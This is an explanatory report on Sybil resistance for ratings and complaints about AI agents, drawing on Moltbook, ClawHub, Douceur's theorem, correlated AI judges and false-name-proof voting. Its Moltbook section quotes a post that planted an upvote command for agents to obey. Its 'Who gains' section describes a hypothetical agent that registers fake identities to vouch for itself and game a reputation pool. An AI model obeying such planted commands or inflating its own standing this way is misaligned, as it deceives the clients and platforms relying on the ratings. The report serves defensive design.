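# Sybil resistance for feedback, complaints and ratings about AI agents

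## How AI agents are rated and how one party can pose as many

In a Sybil attack, one party uses several identities to gain more influence over a system than one party should have. The term comes from computer security, but the attack works on anything that counts each identity separately, such as an online poll, product reviews or a forum vote. Sybil resistance is a system's ability to keep a party's influence close to what it would have with one identity, however many it uses.

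AI agents are an obvious target for Sybil attacks because people and other programs choose, pay, retrain and remove them partly based on what others report about them. Those reports come from accounts, which are easy to create in large numbers. Language models can now write the reports, each in a different voice, and run the accounts that file them, so these attacks no longer need most of the human labour that used to limit them.

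Most of today's agents are language models working in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes how the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its software tools, observes the result, and starts again. An agent acts under the authority of a person or organisation, called its principal. If a company uses an agent to book flights for its staff, the company is the principal. One principal can run many copies of the same agent.

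In this report, the origin of a judgment is the person, organisation or program whose decision produced it, whatever name appears on it. A Sybil identity is one of several accounts, keys or agents that a single party runs and presents as separate parties. A company that openly runs forty agents under its own name has no Sybil identities, but those agents become Sybil identities if they review the company's product as forty unconnected customers.

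### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote, votes feed a score called karma, and the site ranks posts by score. Within days it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that anyone could read and alter its database, which listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site did not limit the rate of registration, so a simple loop could have added millions more. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports that the Wiz researcher Gal Nagli could register a million agents in minutes.

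The ratio of 88 to 1 is an average and probably describes few actual owners. According to NDTV's *Are Moltbook's AI Agents Truly Autonomous?*, Nagli also said he or she had registered hundreds of thousands of accounts with a single agent. If those accounts were among the 1.5 million, one tester supplied more than a tenth of the total. Most registered agents also did nothing visible. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) counted about 120,000 accounts that posted anything over 40 days.

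Still, the case shows that identities on Moltbook took very little effort to create. Registering took one request to the server, with no login, although a human was then supposed to verify the agent by email and a post on X. Wiz counted accounts and owners but did not analyse votes, so the case does not show that anyone rigged the ratings. Wiz did question the integrity of votes and karma during the period when outsiders could write to the database, but that is a different weakness, because someone who can edit a score directly does not need fake voters.

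Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between an agent's karma and how active it was, and the account with the most karma, about 235,000, had four posts. They conclude that the karma came from outside normal activity on the site. Rigged votes, edits to the database or a decision by the operators would each produce that pattern.

The accounts' writing provides better evidence of coordination. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) traced 32% of all comments in a fourteen-day sample to four accounts that acted within a second of each other. Their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes clusters of puppet accounts promoting cryptocurrency tokens and suggests that a small number of operators ran them. The closest example to an attack on the ratings is a post titled "URGENT: Execute these 3 upvotes right now" in the *When Agents Talk*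 (2026) collection. The post contained a command that would make any agent that obeyed it cast votes with its own credentials, but this proves only that someone attempted an attack.

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes an internal post in which a Meta vice-president described Moltbook as a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". In January, the site had lacked this link between agents and owners.

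### What hangs on a judgment

Karma on Moltbook bought attention and little else. Judgments about agents elsewhere carry more weight, and they travel by three main channels.

Users give feedback to an agent's developer, who decides what to train and release, usually by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. OpenAI looks at these signals when it tests a candidate model on a small group of users. In an April 2025 update, it also used them in training as a reward signal, a number that training pushes the model to raise. The model became sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update. According to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks several changes contributed, not only the thumbs data. Its explanation doesn't involve fake accounts, but if ordinary ratings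 can help worsen a widely used model's behavior, they would be a worthwhile target for an attacker who could supply them in bulk.

Complaints go to a platform, which decides whether to hide or suspend the agent, or to a public authority such as a consumer regulator, which decides whether to open an inquiry. On some platforms, the number of complaints can trigger the decision automatically. ClawHub is a public catalogue of add-on "skills" for agents that run on the open-source OpenClaw software. According to early OpenClaw documentation, ClawHub automatically hid a skill once it had more than three unique reports. Someone with four accounts could therefore hide a competitor's skill until a moderator reviewed it. Publishing a skill required a GitHub account at least a week old, but reporting one required only that the user had signed in. The platform capped each user at 20 active reports and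 could ban users for abuse. ClawHub's *Safety and Operations* guide also warns that abuse of reporting can lead to action against the account, but this is a weak deterrent for someone with spare accounts.

A single complaint can also matter more than a single rating. One true report that an agent leaked medical records deserves action even if nobody else files one, so a platform can't protect itself from Sybil identities simply by waiting for many complaints before it acts.

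Agents and their clients also rate each other, and who gets hired and paid depends on these ratings. An agent that needs a translation or a data feed may have to choose among providers it has never dealt with, so it looks up what earlier clients said. Public registries now hold such ratings, including ERC-8004, live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer agent may convert a reputation score directly into a payment, and that the score itself doesn't limit the loss. So far the typical sums are tiny. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied 66 million payments involving agents, worth $6.1 million in all, or about nine cents each. It also notes that simply ranking providers by trade volume doesn't help, because one party can trade with itself under several names.

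### Douceur's result

The Sybil attack got its name in a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research. His colleague Brian Zill suggested the name, after *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder. *The Sybil Attack* is about peer-to-peer systems, in which computers that don't know each other share work such as storing files. These systems keep copies of a file on several machines so that one hostile machine can't destroy it, but this doesn't protect the file if a single machine is posing as all of them.

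Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual parties, from identities, the names or cryptographic keys under which they appear. Other participants see only identities. Douceur shows that without a trusted authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity, an unfamiliar entity can always present more than one identity, except under conditions that no large system can realistically meet.

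Two strangers can directly prove that they are separate parties only by doing something that one of them alone could not. A system might give every newcomer a computing puzzle with a short deadline, but the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants (rounded down). If an old phone has to be able to pass, someone with a thousand times its computing power can hold a thousand names. This limit holds only if everyone takes the test at once. If newcomers can take it one after another, the attacker can reuse the same machine to solve a puzzle for each name, and the number of names has no limit.

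Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not fix this. If a newcomer needs *q* members to vouch for it, an attacker who already controls *q* accepted identities can use them to add as many more as they like. If honest members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with the bare minimum of resources can get multiple identities accepted by showing a different one to each group of *q* members. With 1,000 honest members and *q* set at 10, that yields 100 accepted identities.

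A system without an authority is safe only if everyone has nearly the same resources, all identities are tested simultaneously by everyone, and more identities must vouch for a newcomer than there are hostile parties in the whole system. Douceur thought these conditions could not be justified as assumptions or achieved in practice. They seem no more realistic for ratings of AI agents, where one rater may be a person with a phone and another a company with a rented data centre. An early review of 90 papers, *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, found no general solution and noted that most proposals still relied on testing participants' resources.

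Douceur's theorem rules out telling strangers apart without an authority, but that doesn't make ratings hopeless. Many systems have an authority, sometimes without their designers realizing it. Douceur's example was a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the body that allocates addresses. Similarly, a platform that counts GitHub accounts can trust its count only as far as GitHub controls who opens them. One response is to build a better authority, such as one that issues personhood credentials, which show that the holder is a real person with a single credential from that issuer. Another is to accept that false identities will get in and limit how much they can change the outcome, a problem that Douceur's theorem doesn't address.

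### What is not a Sybil attack

A rush of similar judgments about one agent can have other causes, and the remedies differ.

Two companies can collude by agreeing to give each other's agents five stars. Both companies exist and each rates once, so even a perfect identity check would find nothing wrong, although the content of the ratings is false. Paid reviews are harder to classify. Reid and colleagues offer teams of outsourced reviewers as a human parallel to the Sybil attack, and the effect on a score can be the same. But if a provider pays 200 people to praise its agent from their own accounts, the judgments all originate with the provider, yet none of the accounts is a Sybil identity. Proving that each account belongs to a different person would not stop this.

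A spammer doesn't need to pose as many parties. On 31 January 2026, two campaigns on Moltbook linked to the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman produced 7,179 abusive or deceptive posts, according to *When Agents Talk*. Limiting each account to one vote would stop a spammer from voting 7,000 times from the same account, but not from voting once from each of 7,000 accounts.

The most worrying case is an honest campaign that looks like a Sybil attack. Suppose a coding agent deletes people's files, someone describes the fault on a forum and posts a complaint template, and a thousand users who lost files send it in that evening. The complaints arrive together and in nearly the same words, as they might in a crude Sybil attack, but each comes from a person who had the problem and decided to report it. Filtering them out would discard a thousand valid complaints, to the benefit of the agent's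 provider.

### Who gains

An agent's provider is the most likely culprit, since better ratings bring customers. Raising a score in this way is called inflation, and it already happens. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004 registries and found that removing feedback with signs of Sybil activity lowered the median score by 15.9 points among working agents that also had other feedback.

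A rival, or someone who dislikes the provider, wants to suppress an agent rather than promote it. Suppression can take less effort than promotion where a few complaints trigger an automatic penalty, as they did under ClawHub's early rule, because the attacker only needs to get past the threshold, not build a believable record of satisfied customers.

An agent may also arrive at this tactic itself. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent whose standing depends on a shared reputation pool. Instead of earning a record, it registers further identities, which report good dealings with it and vouch for one another, until a counterparty checking the pool sees a popular and well-reviewed partner. The agent does this without being told to cheat, because a larger number of endorsers counts as a sign of trust in the pool and registering more of them is a way to score well. An agent could also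 take over other parties' agents and act through them. The accounts would then be real and separately owned, but their judgments would all come from the same agent.

Their scenario is an illustration, and they don't claim to have seen it in practice. It makes blame harder to assign, because a program produces the false ratings and its principal may not know about them. Reid and colleagues propose tying every agent identity to a verified principal, so that a reputation system can disregard endorsements that all trace back to the same one. That would work whether or not the principal ordered the fraud, provided that somebody can verify the principals.

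## When many reports count as independent evidence

A platform that verified the principal behind every account could stop one party from voting forty times. It still wouldn't know how much forty votes from forty parties prove, because the parties may all rely on the same rumour or the same language model. Counting reports doesn't distinguish between the number of identities that filed one, the number of people behind those identities, and the number of those people who are independent witnesses.

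### Accounts, people and witnesses

Moltbook had far more identities than people controlling them. Wiz also found that the site had no way to verify whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, so someone could raise the agent count without running any agents.

It is also common for many people to report something that hardly any of them witnessed independently. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI updated its usage policies, which said that nobody should use ChatGPT for tailored legal or medical advice without involving a licensed professional. A post on X then claimed that ChatGPT would stop giving health or legal advice. The post drew more than 2.4 million views, according to Black Dot Research's *Will ChatGPT stop providing health or legal advice?* (2025). Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* says users repeated the claim "in swarms", and Bloomberg Government's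 *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that some lawyers wrongly celebrated an outright ban.

OpenAI said the model's behavior had not changed, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. ChatGPT suggested remedies and gave painkiller doses when Black Dot Research asked it about a headache. Black Dot still rated the claim "somewhat true" because the policy did exclude tailored professional advice, but the claim was false as a report of what ChatGPT does.

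Suppose a thousand of the people who repeated the post's claim that ChatGPT refuses medical questions had also filed complaints saying so. Each would be a real person with one account who had decided to complain, so the complaints would have a thousand origins. Yet few of these people would have had ChatGPT refuse a medical question they asked. Nearly all the evidence would come from the one post, and checking that each complainant was a different person would not reveal this.

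A platform that counts identities can also undercount witnesses. If forty employees report separate failures through one company account, it will count them as one witness.

Two reports are independent here if someone who already knows whether the agent is at fault learns nothing about one report from seeing the other. The reports may well agree, but only because of the truth about the agent.

### What three complaints prove

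Suppose 1% of agents have a certain fault, and a user is ten times likelier to complain of it if the agent really has it. Before any complaint, the odds of a fault are 1 to 99. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies those odds by ten for each independent complaint:

- one complaint makes the odds 10 to 99, a chance of about 9%;
- two make them 100 to 99, about 50%;
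- three make them 1,000 to 99, about 91%.

If all three complaints come from one party, the second and third add no evidence. Once that party has decided to complain, it can file the other two whether or not the fault is real, so the chance of a real fault stays at about 9%.

A platform that can't tell how its complaints are related therefore faces a range from 9% to 91%. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies a decision-maker who knows how good each source is but not how the sources correlate. When there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, such as suspending an agent or leaving it up, the paper shows that a strategy with the best guaranteed result uses one source and ignores the rest. This worst-case strategy is probably too cautious for a platform that has some idea of where its complaints come from, but a platform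 with no idea can't count on a second complaint to improve its decision.

### The forgery ceiling

So far, nobody has attacked the agent. Suppose now that 2% of innocent agents are targets of a forged campaign, which produces as many convincing complaints as the attacker wants. Let F stand for "the agent has the fault" and C for "these complaints arrive". By Bayes' rule:

odds of F after C = (odds of F before C) × P(C if F) / P(C if not F)

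P(C if F) can't exceed 1, and P(C if not F) can't fall below 0.02 because forgery alone produces the complaints that often. The complaints can therefore multiply the odds of F by at most 1/0.02, or 50. Odds of 1 to 99 become at most 50 to 99, a chance of 50/149, or about 34%.

This limit doesn't depend on the number of complaints, because an attacker who can easily create identities can supply as many as they like. If *p* is the prior chance of a fault and *f* is the chance that an agent without the fault is targeted by such a campaign, complaints alone can raise the probability of a fault to at most *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). For complaints alone to raise the probability of this fault above 50%, *f* would have to be below about 1%, and reaching 90% would require *f* to be below about one in 900.

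The figure can be as high as 34% only if every faulty agent attracts this many complaints. If only half of them do, it is at most about 20%.

How high *f* is depends on how hard the complaints are to fake, so language models raise it most for detailed, distinctive complaints.

Getting past the ceiling takes evidence that the forger can't produce. Suppose the platform runs its own test, which is twenty times more likely to show the fault if the agent has it than if it doesn't. A positive result moves the odds of a fault from 50:99 to 1,000:99, which raises the probability from 34% to 91%, more than any number of further complaints could.

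Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found a similar limit in police identity parades. In their model, a witness at an unbiased parade picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. At a biased parade, the witness picks the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. If 1% of parades are biased and the prior chance of guilt is 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the chance of guilt to 95%. Extra witnesses can even weaken the case. If only one parade in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three, because witnesses at an unbiased parade often fail to recognise the culprit, so unanimity among many witnesses suggests bias.

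This second result applies to AI agents only where the platform knows who didn't complain. A thousand complaints from a million users are far from unanimous. But if a platform polls all forty of an agent's customers and all forty describe the same intermittent fault, it should consider whether somebody arranged the answers.

### The effective number of reports

Most groups of raters fall between fully independent and copies of one another. A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a group into an equivalent number of independent raters.

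Take *n* raters who each give a score with some random error, and call the variance of that error *s*². If the errors are independent, the variance of the average score is *s*²/*n*, so it shrinks towards zero as raters join. If each pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance is *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting this equal to *s*²/*m* gives the number *m* of independent raters whose average would be just as precise:

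*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a hundred raters and *r* = 0.1, this is 100/10.9, or about nine. With a thousand raters it is 9.9, and it never exceeds 10, because the formula approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows. *Odds Law* (2026) derives the same expression from a model in which all the raters share a hidden cause. Averaging cancels each rater's private error but not the error they share. Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

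A modest-looking average correlation can hide a Sybil attack. Suppose fifty raters are independent and another fifty are copies of one party. The average correlation across all pairs is about 0.25, and the formula gives 3.9 effective raters. If the platform spotted the copies and counted them as one, it would have 51. The fake identities therefore destroy most of the information in the honest ratings. They also bias the score, which the formula doesn't measure because it deals with random error and an attacker's error is deliberate.

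### Condorcet's jury theorem

Much of the confidence people place in large counts rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the voters are independent and each has the same chance of being right, above one half, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time with three voters and 98% with 101.

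Raters who vote in secret and never talk may still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that votes that don't influence one another can still have common causes, such as the same evidence or the same way of framing the problem, and that these usually make voters right or wrong together.

One way to try to restore independence is to hold the common causes fixed. Once everyone has read the post about ChatGPT, knowing whether one reader fell for it may not help us predict whether the next will. But Condorcet's theorem also requires competence, and people who have read a misleading post may be more often wrong than right. Adding such voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time.

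Correlation also limits how accurate a very large group can be. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model each voter's judgment as a shared component plus a private one. If each voter is right with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their underlying judgments, the error rate of a majority vote approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ) as the number of voters grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and Hai measured a ρ of about 0.6 between AI models from different families. At that correlation, if each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority of an unlimited number of voters would still be wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single voter.

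*Bridging Dependence* (2026) concludes that anyone who bases a safety claim on this kind of voting needs a measurement of the correlation. Several such measurements now exist for AI raters.

### AI raters that err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. It also compares 20 models' ratings of 1,800 résumé-job pairs. Models that know the answer will agree for a good reason, so the leaderboard analysis includes only questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measures how often they picked the same wrong answer. Random picking would give 33% on the 71-model leaderboard and about 13% on the 349-model one. The actual averages were 60% and 42%.

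Models from the same company or with the same base architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when company and architecture differed, which suggests that better models won't be more independent raters. Different brand names are also weak evidence that two models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

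The random baseline probably makes the models look somewhat more alike than they are, since some wrong answers would tempt anybody. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) dealt with this more carefully. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on items that a hundred people had already labelled. Their nine votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Hard items explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, and at most about a third in a finer analysis that included two more datasets.

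Human panels had about twice as many effective votes, 4.0 to 5.8. Kohli estimated this range from ten labels drawn at random for each item, so it applies to strangers picked from a crowd and not to a thousand followers of one account.

Newer models are no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two answers, as people do when they compare chatbots. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy on one test, but together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check labels for online shopping data, 21 judge configurations were worth 2.6 effective votes.

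| Raters | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 21 judge configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Treating related reports as independent evidence can change which agent appears to be better. When Hossain and colleagues counted every vote from ten AI judges as a separate observation, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that disappeared when they counted each test item only once.

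When agents rate other agents, two hundred companies might each have a purchasing agent that runs on the same model and rates the same translation service. None of these agents is a Sybil identity, and checking their owners would turn up nothing wrong. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same model family had an error correlation of 0.53. At that level, two hundred raters provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones. If the translation service found a phrase that persuaded one of these agents to give it five stars, the phrase would probably work on most of the others. The provider would get the effect of a Sybil attack without creating any accounts. Credentials that tie each agent to its owner, discussed in a later section, don't address this.

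The 1.9 figure may be too pessimistic, because the judges in these experiments all looked at the same items, whereas each purchasing agent sees its own translation. The evidence on how much such differences help is mixed. Li and Hai ran each of 28 models several times on the same cases and found that the repeats were nearly identical, so a majority of three runs was hardly better than one run. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference in Kohli's tests. But in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers built on one model received different examples and context, and between 24% and 30% of each classifier's errors were unique to it. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best of the three. It seems that copies of a model become somewhat independent when they receive different evidence, but hardly at all when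 only their instructions differ. None of these experiments measured agents rating their own transactions.

Mixing models of different strength helps more. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so raters need to be accurate as well as independent.

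### When the shared cause is the fault itself

One objection to discounting correlated reports is that it might throw out the best evidence. The complaints from the thousand users whose files a coding agent deleted are strongly correlated, but their shared cause is what the platform wants to know about.

Discounting correlated complaints is a mistake when the correlation comes only from the fault itself. In the earlier example, 1% of agents have the fault. If a user complains 50% of the time when the agent has it and 5% of the time when it doesn't, the chance that a given user will complain is about 5.5% before anyone has done so. After one complaint, the chance that the next user complains rises to about 9%, because the fault now looks more likely. The complaints are correlated, but they are still independent in the sense defined earlier, and each should multiply the odds of a fault by the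 full factor of ten. If independent witnesses' complaints showed no correlation at all, they would carry no information about the fault.

So the *r* in the formula has to be the correlation between the raters' errors. Agreement between raters is a poor substitute, but it is all a platform can see until it finds out the truth in some cases. Hossain and colleagues show how much the two can differ. They altered the answer key so that, on up to 20% of the items, a biased group of judges had swung the majority to the wrong answer. The correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number calculated from it rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority's decisions became less reliable. They recommend checking a small set of cases with trusted answers, about a hundred in their experiments. A platform could do the same by investigating a random sample of complaints.

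Reports can also be independent on one question and not on another. Each of the thousand users looked at their own disk, so together their reports leave little doubt that files disappeared. But the users may all have inferred in the same way that the agent deleted them. If a storage provider failed that evening, they would all be wrong to blame the agent, even though their files were gone. More complaints wouldn't show whether the agent was responsible, but its activity logs might. People may also complain because they expect others to. Economists have modelled this for cases with several accusers, and a later section covers it.

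Partly correlated reports are still useful: a hundred raters who amount to only nine effective ones are better than one rater. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) replaced Condorcet's independence premise with more defensible ones and proved that large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. The results for AI panels are less consistent. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat every one of its judges, but in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) the majority of fifteen models was right 84% of the time and the best single model 91%. At least one of the fifteen had the right answer on 98% of the questions, but the vote couldn't show which one. A platform can rely on its best rater only if it knows which rater that is, and finding out again requires cases where it knows the truth.

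When a thousand complaints are written from one template, whether each person saw the fault themselves matters much more than the shared wording. The platform could ask each person for details the template couldn't supply, such as the name of a lost file and the time of the task. A language model can invent these details as easily as it can reword the complaint, so they help only if the platform can check them against its own records.

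## What a counting rule can guarantee when identities are cheap

Many platforms never check individual reports. They put every rating into a formula and publish the result, so the formula limits how much damage false ratings can do. A better formula helps while fake identities are a minority, but if identities are free, an attacker can always become the majority. Economists and computer scientists have proved that no formula can then respond to honest raters, treat everyone alike and give nobody a reason to create extra identities.

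### How many fake ratings it takes

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, and an attacker wants to raise the mean to *t* on a scale that ends at *v*. The attacker does best by giving the top score every time. After *k* fake ratings the mean is (*nm* + *kv*)/(*n* + *k*), and this reaches *t* when

*k* ≥ *n*(*t* − *m*)/(*v* − *t*)

with the result rounded up to a whole number. An agent with 20 ratings averaging 80 out of 100 needs 20 fake 100s to reach 90. Reaching 95 takes 60, because a rating of 100 adds less when the mean is already close to 100.

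Lowering a score works the same way, with the bottom of the scale in place of the top. If the scale starts at 0, lowering this agent from 80 to 70 takes only three fake zeros. Well-rated agents have scores near the top of the scale, so a rival needs far fewer identities to lower their scores than they would need to raise them by the same amount.

The number of fake ratings needed to shift an agent's average by a given amount grows in proportion to its number of honest ratings. An agent with 2,000 honest ratings averaging 80 would need 2,000 fake ratings of 100 to reach 90. New agents have few ratings, so their averages are the easiest to rig, either up or down.

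All this assumes that the scale has a minimum and a maximum. Without them, a single extreme rating can move the mean to any value. The ERC-8004 registries let raters decide what a score measures, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that a single input could move an agent's aggregated score.

### Medians, trimming and caps

Statisticians compare formulas by their breakdown point, the smallest share of the data an attacker must control to move the result anywhere, whatever the honest data are. If ratings have no upper or lower limit, the mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single rating can move it anywhere, however many honest ratings there are. The median, the middle rating when all are sorted, has a breakdown point of one half. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the ratings from each end and averages the rest. Its breakdown point is the share dropped from each end.

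If an agent has 20 honest ratings, adding ten fake ratings of 100 can move the median only to a point between the 15th and 16th lowest honest ratings. Adding 21 fake ratings of 100 makes the median 100, whatever the honest ratings are.

A few fakes can have a large effect even on a rule with a high breakdown point, such as the median. If ten honest raters give 60 and ten give 100, the median is 80, and one fake rating of 100 moves it to 100. The same fake would raise the mean by less than a point. Ratings of AI agents may often split like this, since many tasks either succeed or fail.

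Trimming can even remove every honest rating. Suppose a platform drops the top and bottom quarter of all ratings, and an attacker adds 60 fake 100s to 20 honest ratings below 100. The 20 honest ratings are now the bottom quarter of the 80, so the platform discards them all as outliers. Capping each identity's weight doesn't help either, because the attacker can spread the same influence over more accounts.

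A cleverer formula can't raise the breakdown point above one half. Suppose half of an agent's raters give it 90 and the other half give it 20. Either group could be the honest one, and a formula that uses only the ratings must produce the same score either way. A breakdown point of one half therefore guarantees something only if the platform knows that most of its identities are honest. When identities are free, an attacker can create enough fake ones to outnumber the honest ones.

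### Votes that nobody gains by repeating

Instead of limiting the damage from extra votes, a platform could look for a voting rule under which casting them never helps. Economists call such a rule false-name-proof. Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which rules qualify if they must also meet three other conditions:

- the rule looks only at the votes and ignores who cast them;
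- it treats the options alike, a property called neutrality;
- nobody ever does better by staying away, which Conitzer calls participation.

All qualifying rules have the same form. With some fixed probability, the rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If not, the rule picks one of the two with equal probability.

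Suppose three translation agents compete for a "recommended" badge and 1,000 customers vote. Even if all 1,000 rank agent A first, A has at most a two-in-three chance of winning, because the rule may draw the other two agents. If a single customer ranks A last, A's chance drops to one in three, the same as if the platform had picked the winner at random.

The damage occurs because the result of a voting rule that satisfies both false-name-proofness and participation can't depend on how many people cast the same vote. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, give a short proof for rules that don't use chance. Instead of full false-name-proofness, it needs only the weaker condition that a voter never gains by casting exact copies of their own vote. Suppose a voter adds one copy. By that condition, the voter can't prefer the result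 with the copy. But the rule must treat the copy like the vote of a second person with the same preferences, and participation requires that this person never loses by voting. The result with the copy is therefore neither better nor worse for either of them. Since the proof assumes that nobody is indifferent between two options, the result must be the same with or without the copy.

The rule therefore depends on which opinions people hold, not on how many people hold them. It treats a vote of 999 to 1 the same as a vote of 1 to 1, and if it favors neither option, it can settle a 1 to 1 tie only by a coin toss.

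A platform could give up neutrality and favour one outcome by default. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a related result for voters who choose any number of items from a list, such as which skills to remove from a catalogue, when a voter's opinion of one item doesn't depend on what happens to the others. A rule that is false-name-proof, gives nobody a reason to lie and allows every possible outcome must require either a single vote or everyone's vote to select each item. A threshold of four reports, like ClawHub's early one, fits neither case, so somebody with one grievance can gain by inventing three more reporters.

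Neither of the permitted rules looks attractive for complaints. If one report is enough to remove a skill, extra identities add nothing because a rival can already remove it with one. If removal has to be unanimous, the skill's own publisher can block it.

These theorems use a strict standard, under which no voter has a reason to cast extra votes, whatever that voter wants and whatever everyone else does. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, mention a weaker, probabilistic definition, to which the impossibility results don't directly apply. The theorems also assume that votes are the only input, so they don't limit what a platform can learn by testing the agent itself.

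### Copying the whole network

When agents rate one another, ratings from well-rated agents can count for more. The aggregator then computes every member's score from the network of endorsements. In *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) studied whether such a system can stop members from improving their position with Sybil identities.

Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric system is Sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as those that give everybody the same score. In a discussion of Sybil defences, Traupman describes symmetric systems as those in which relabelling the members leaves the scores unchanged. A member's score therefore depends only on its place in the pattern of endorsements. Some asymmetric systems are Sybilproof, according to the summary in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026).

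The proof uses an attack that copies the whole network. Suppose there are 100 agents and the attacker's agent ranks 60th. The attacker registers 100 new identities and has them endorse one another in the same pattern as the originals. Every original agent now has a twin in an identical position, and a symmetric system has to give twins the same score. The attacker owns the top agent's twin and has therefore moved from 60th place to joint first without any new endorsements from anyone else. With ten copies of the network, the attacker would hold ten of the eleven joint first places.

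To copy the pattern, the attacker has to see it, but this is easy on a public blockchain registry.

No honest agent endorses anyone in the copy, so a client that calculated scores outward from a party it already trusted would ignore the whole copy. Such a system isn't symmetric in Cheng and Friedman's sense, because it treats the trusted party differently from everyone else.

Choosing a starting point doesn't prevent every Sybil attack. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) retell an earlier proof by Seuken and Parkes. Suppose a provider has done good work for a client, and a newcomer then does some work for the provider. If the client's system gives the newcomer any credit, the provider can invent a newcomer and report the same work from it. The system treats unfamiliar identities alike, so it has to credit the fake one too.

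Stannat and colleagues object that the provider must first do real work for the client to carry out this attack. When they count that work as part of what the attack requires, the impossibility result no longer holds. They require that the attacker's total gain stay within some fixed multiple of what the attacker really contributed. The total matters because a rule can stop any one Sybil identity from outranking its owner and still let a thousand of them collect a little credit each.

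*Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) also describes Cheng and Friedman's definition as very strong, and limits the damage rather than meeting it. In its system, a random walk follows endorsements from agent to agent and occasionally restarts elsewhere. An agent's score is the chance that the walk reaches it before a restart. Agents can't raise their own scores by endorsing others, and Sybil identities help only because the walk may start from them.

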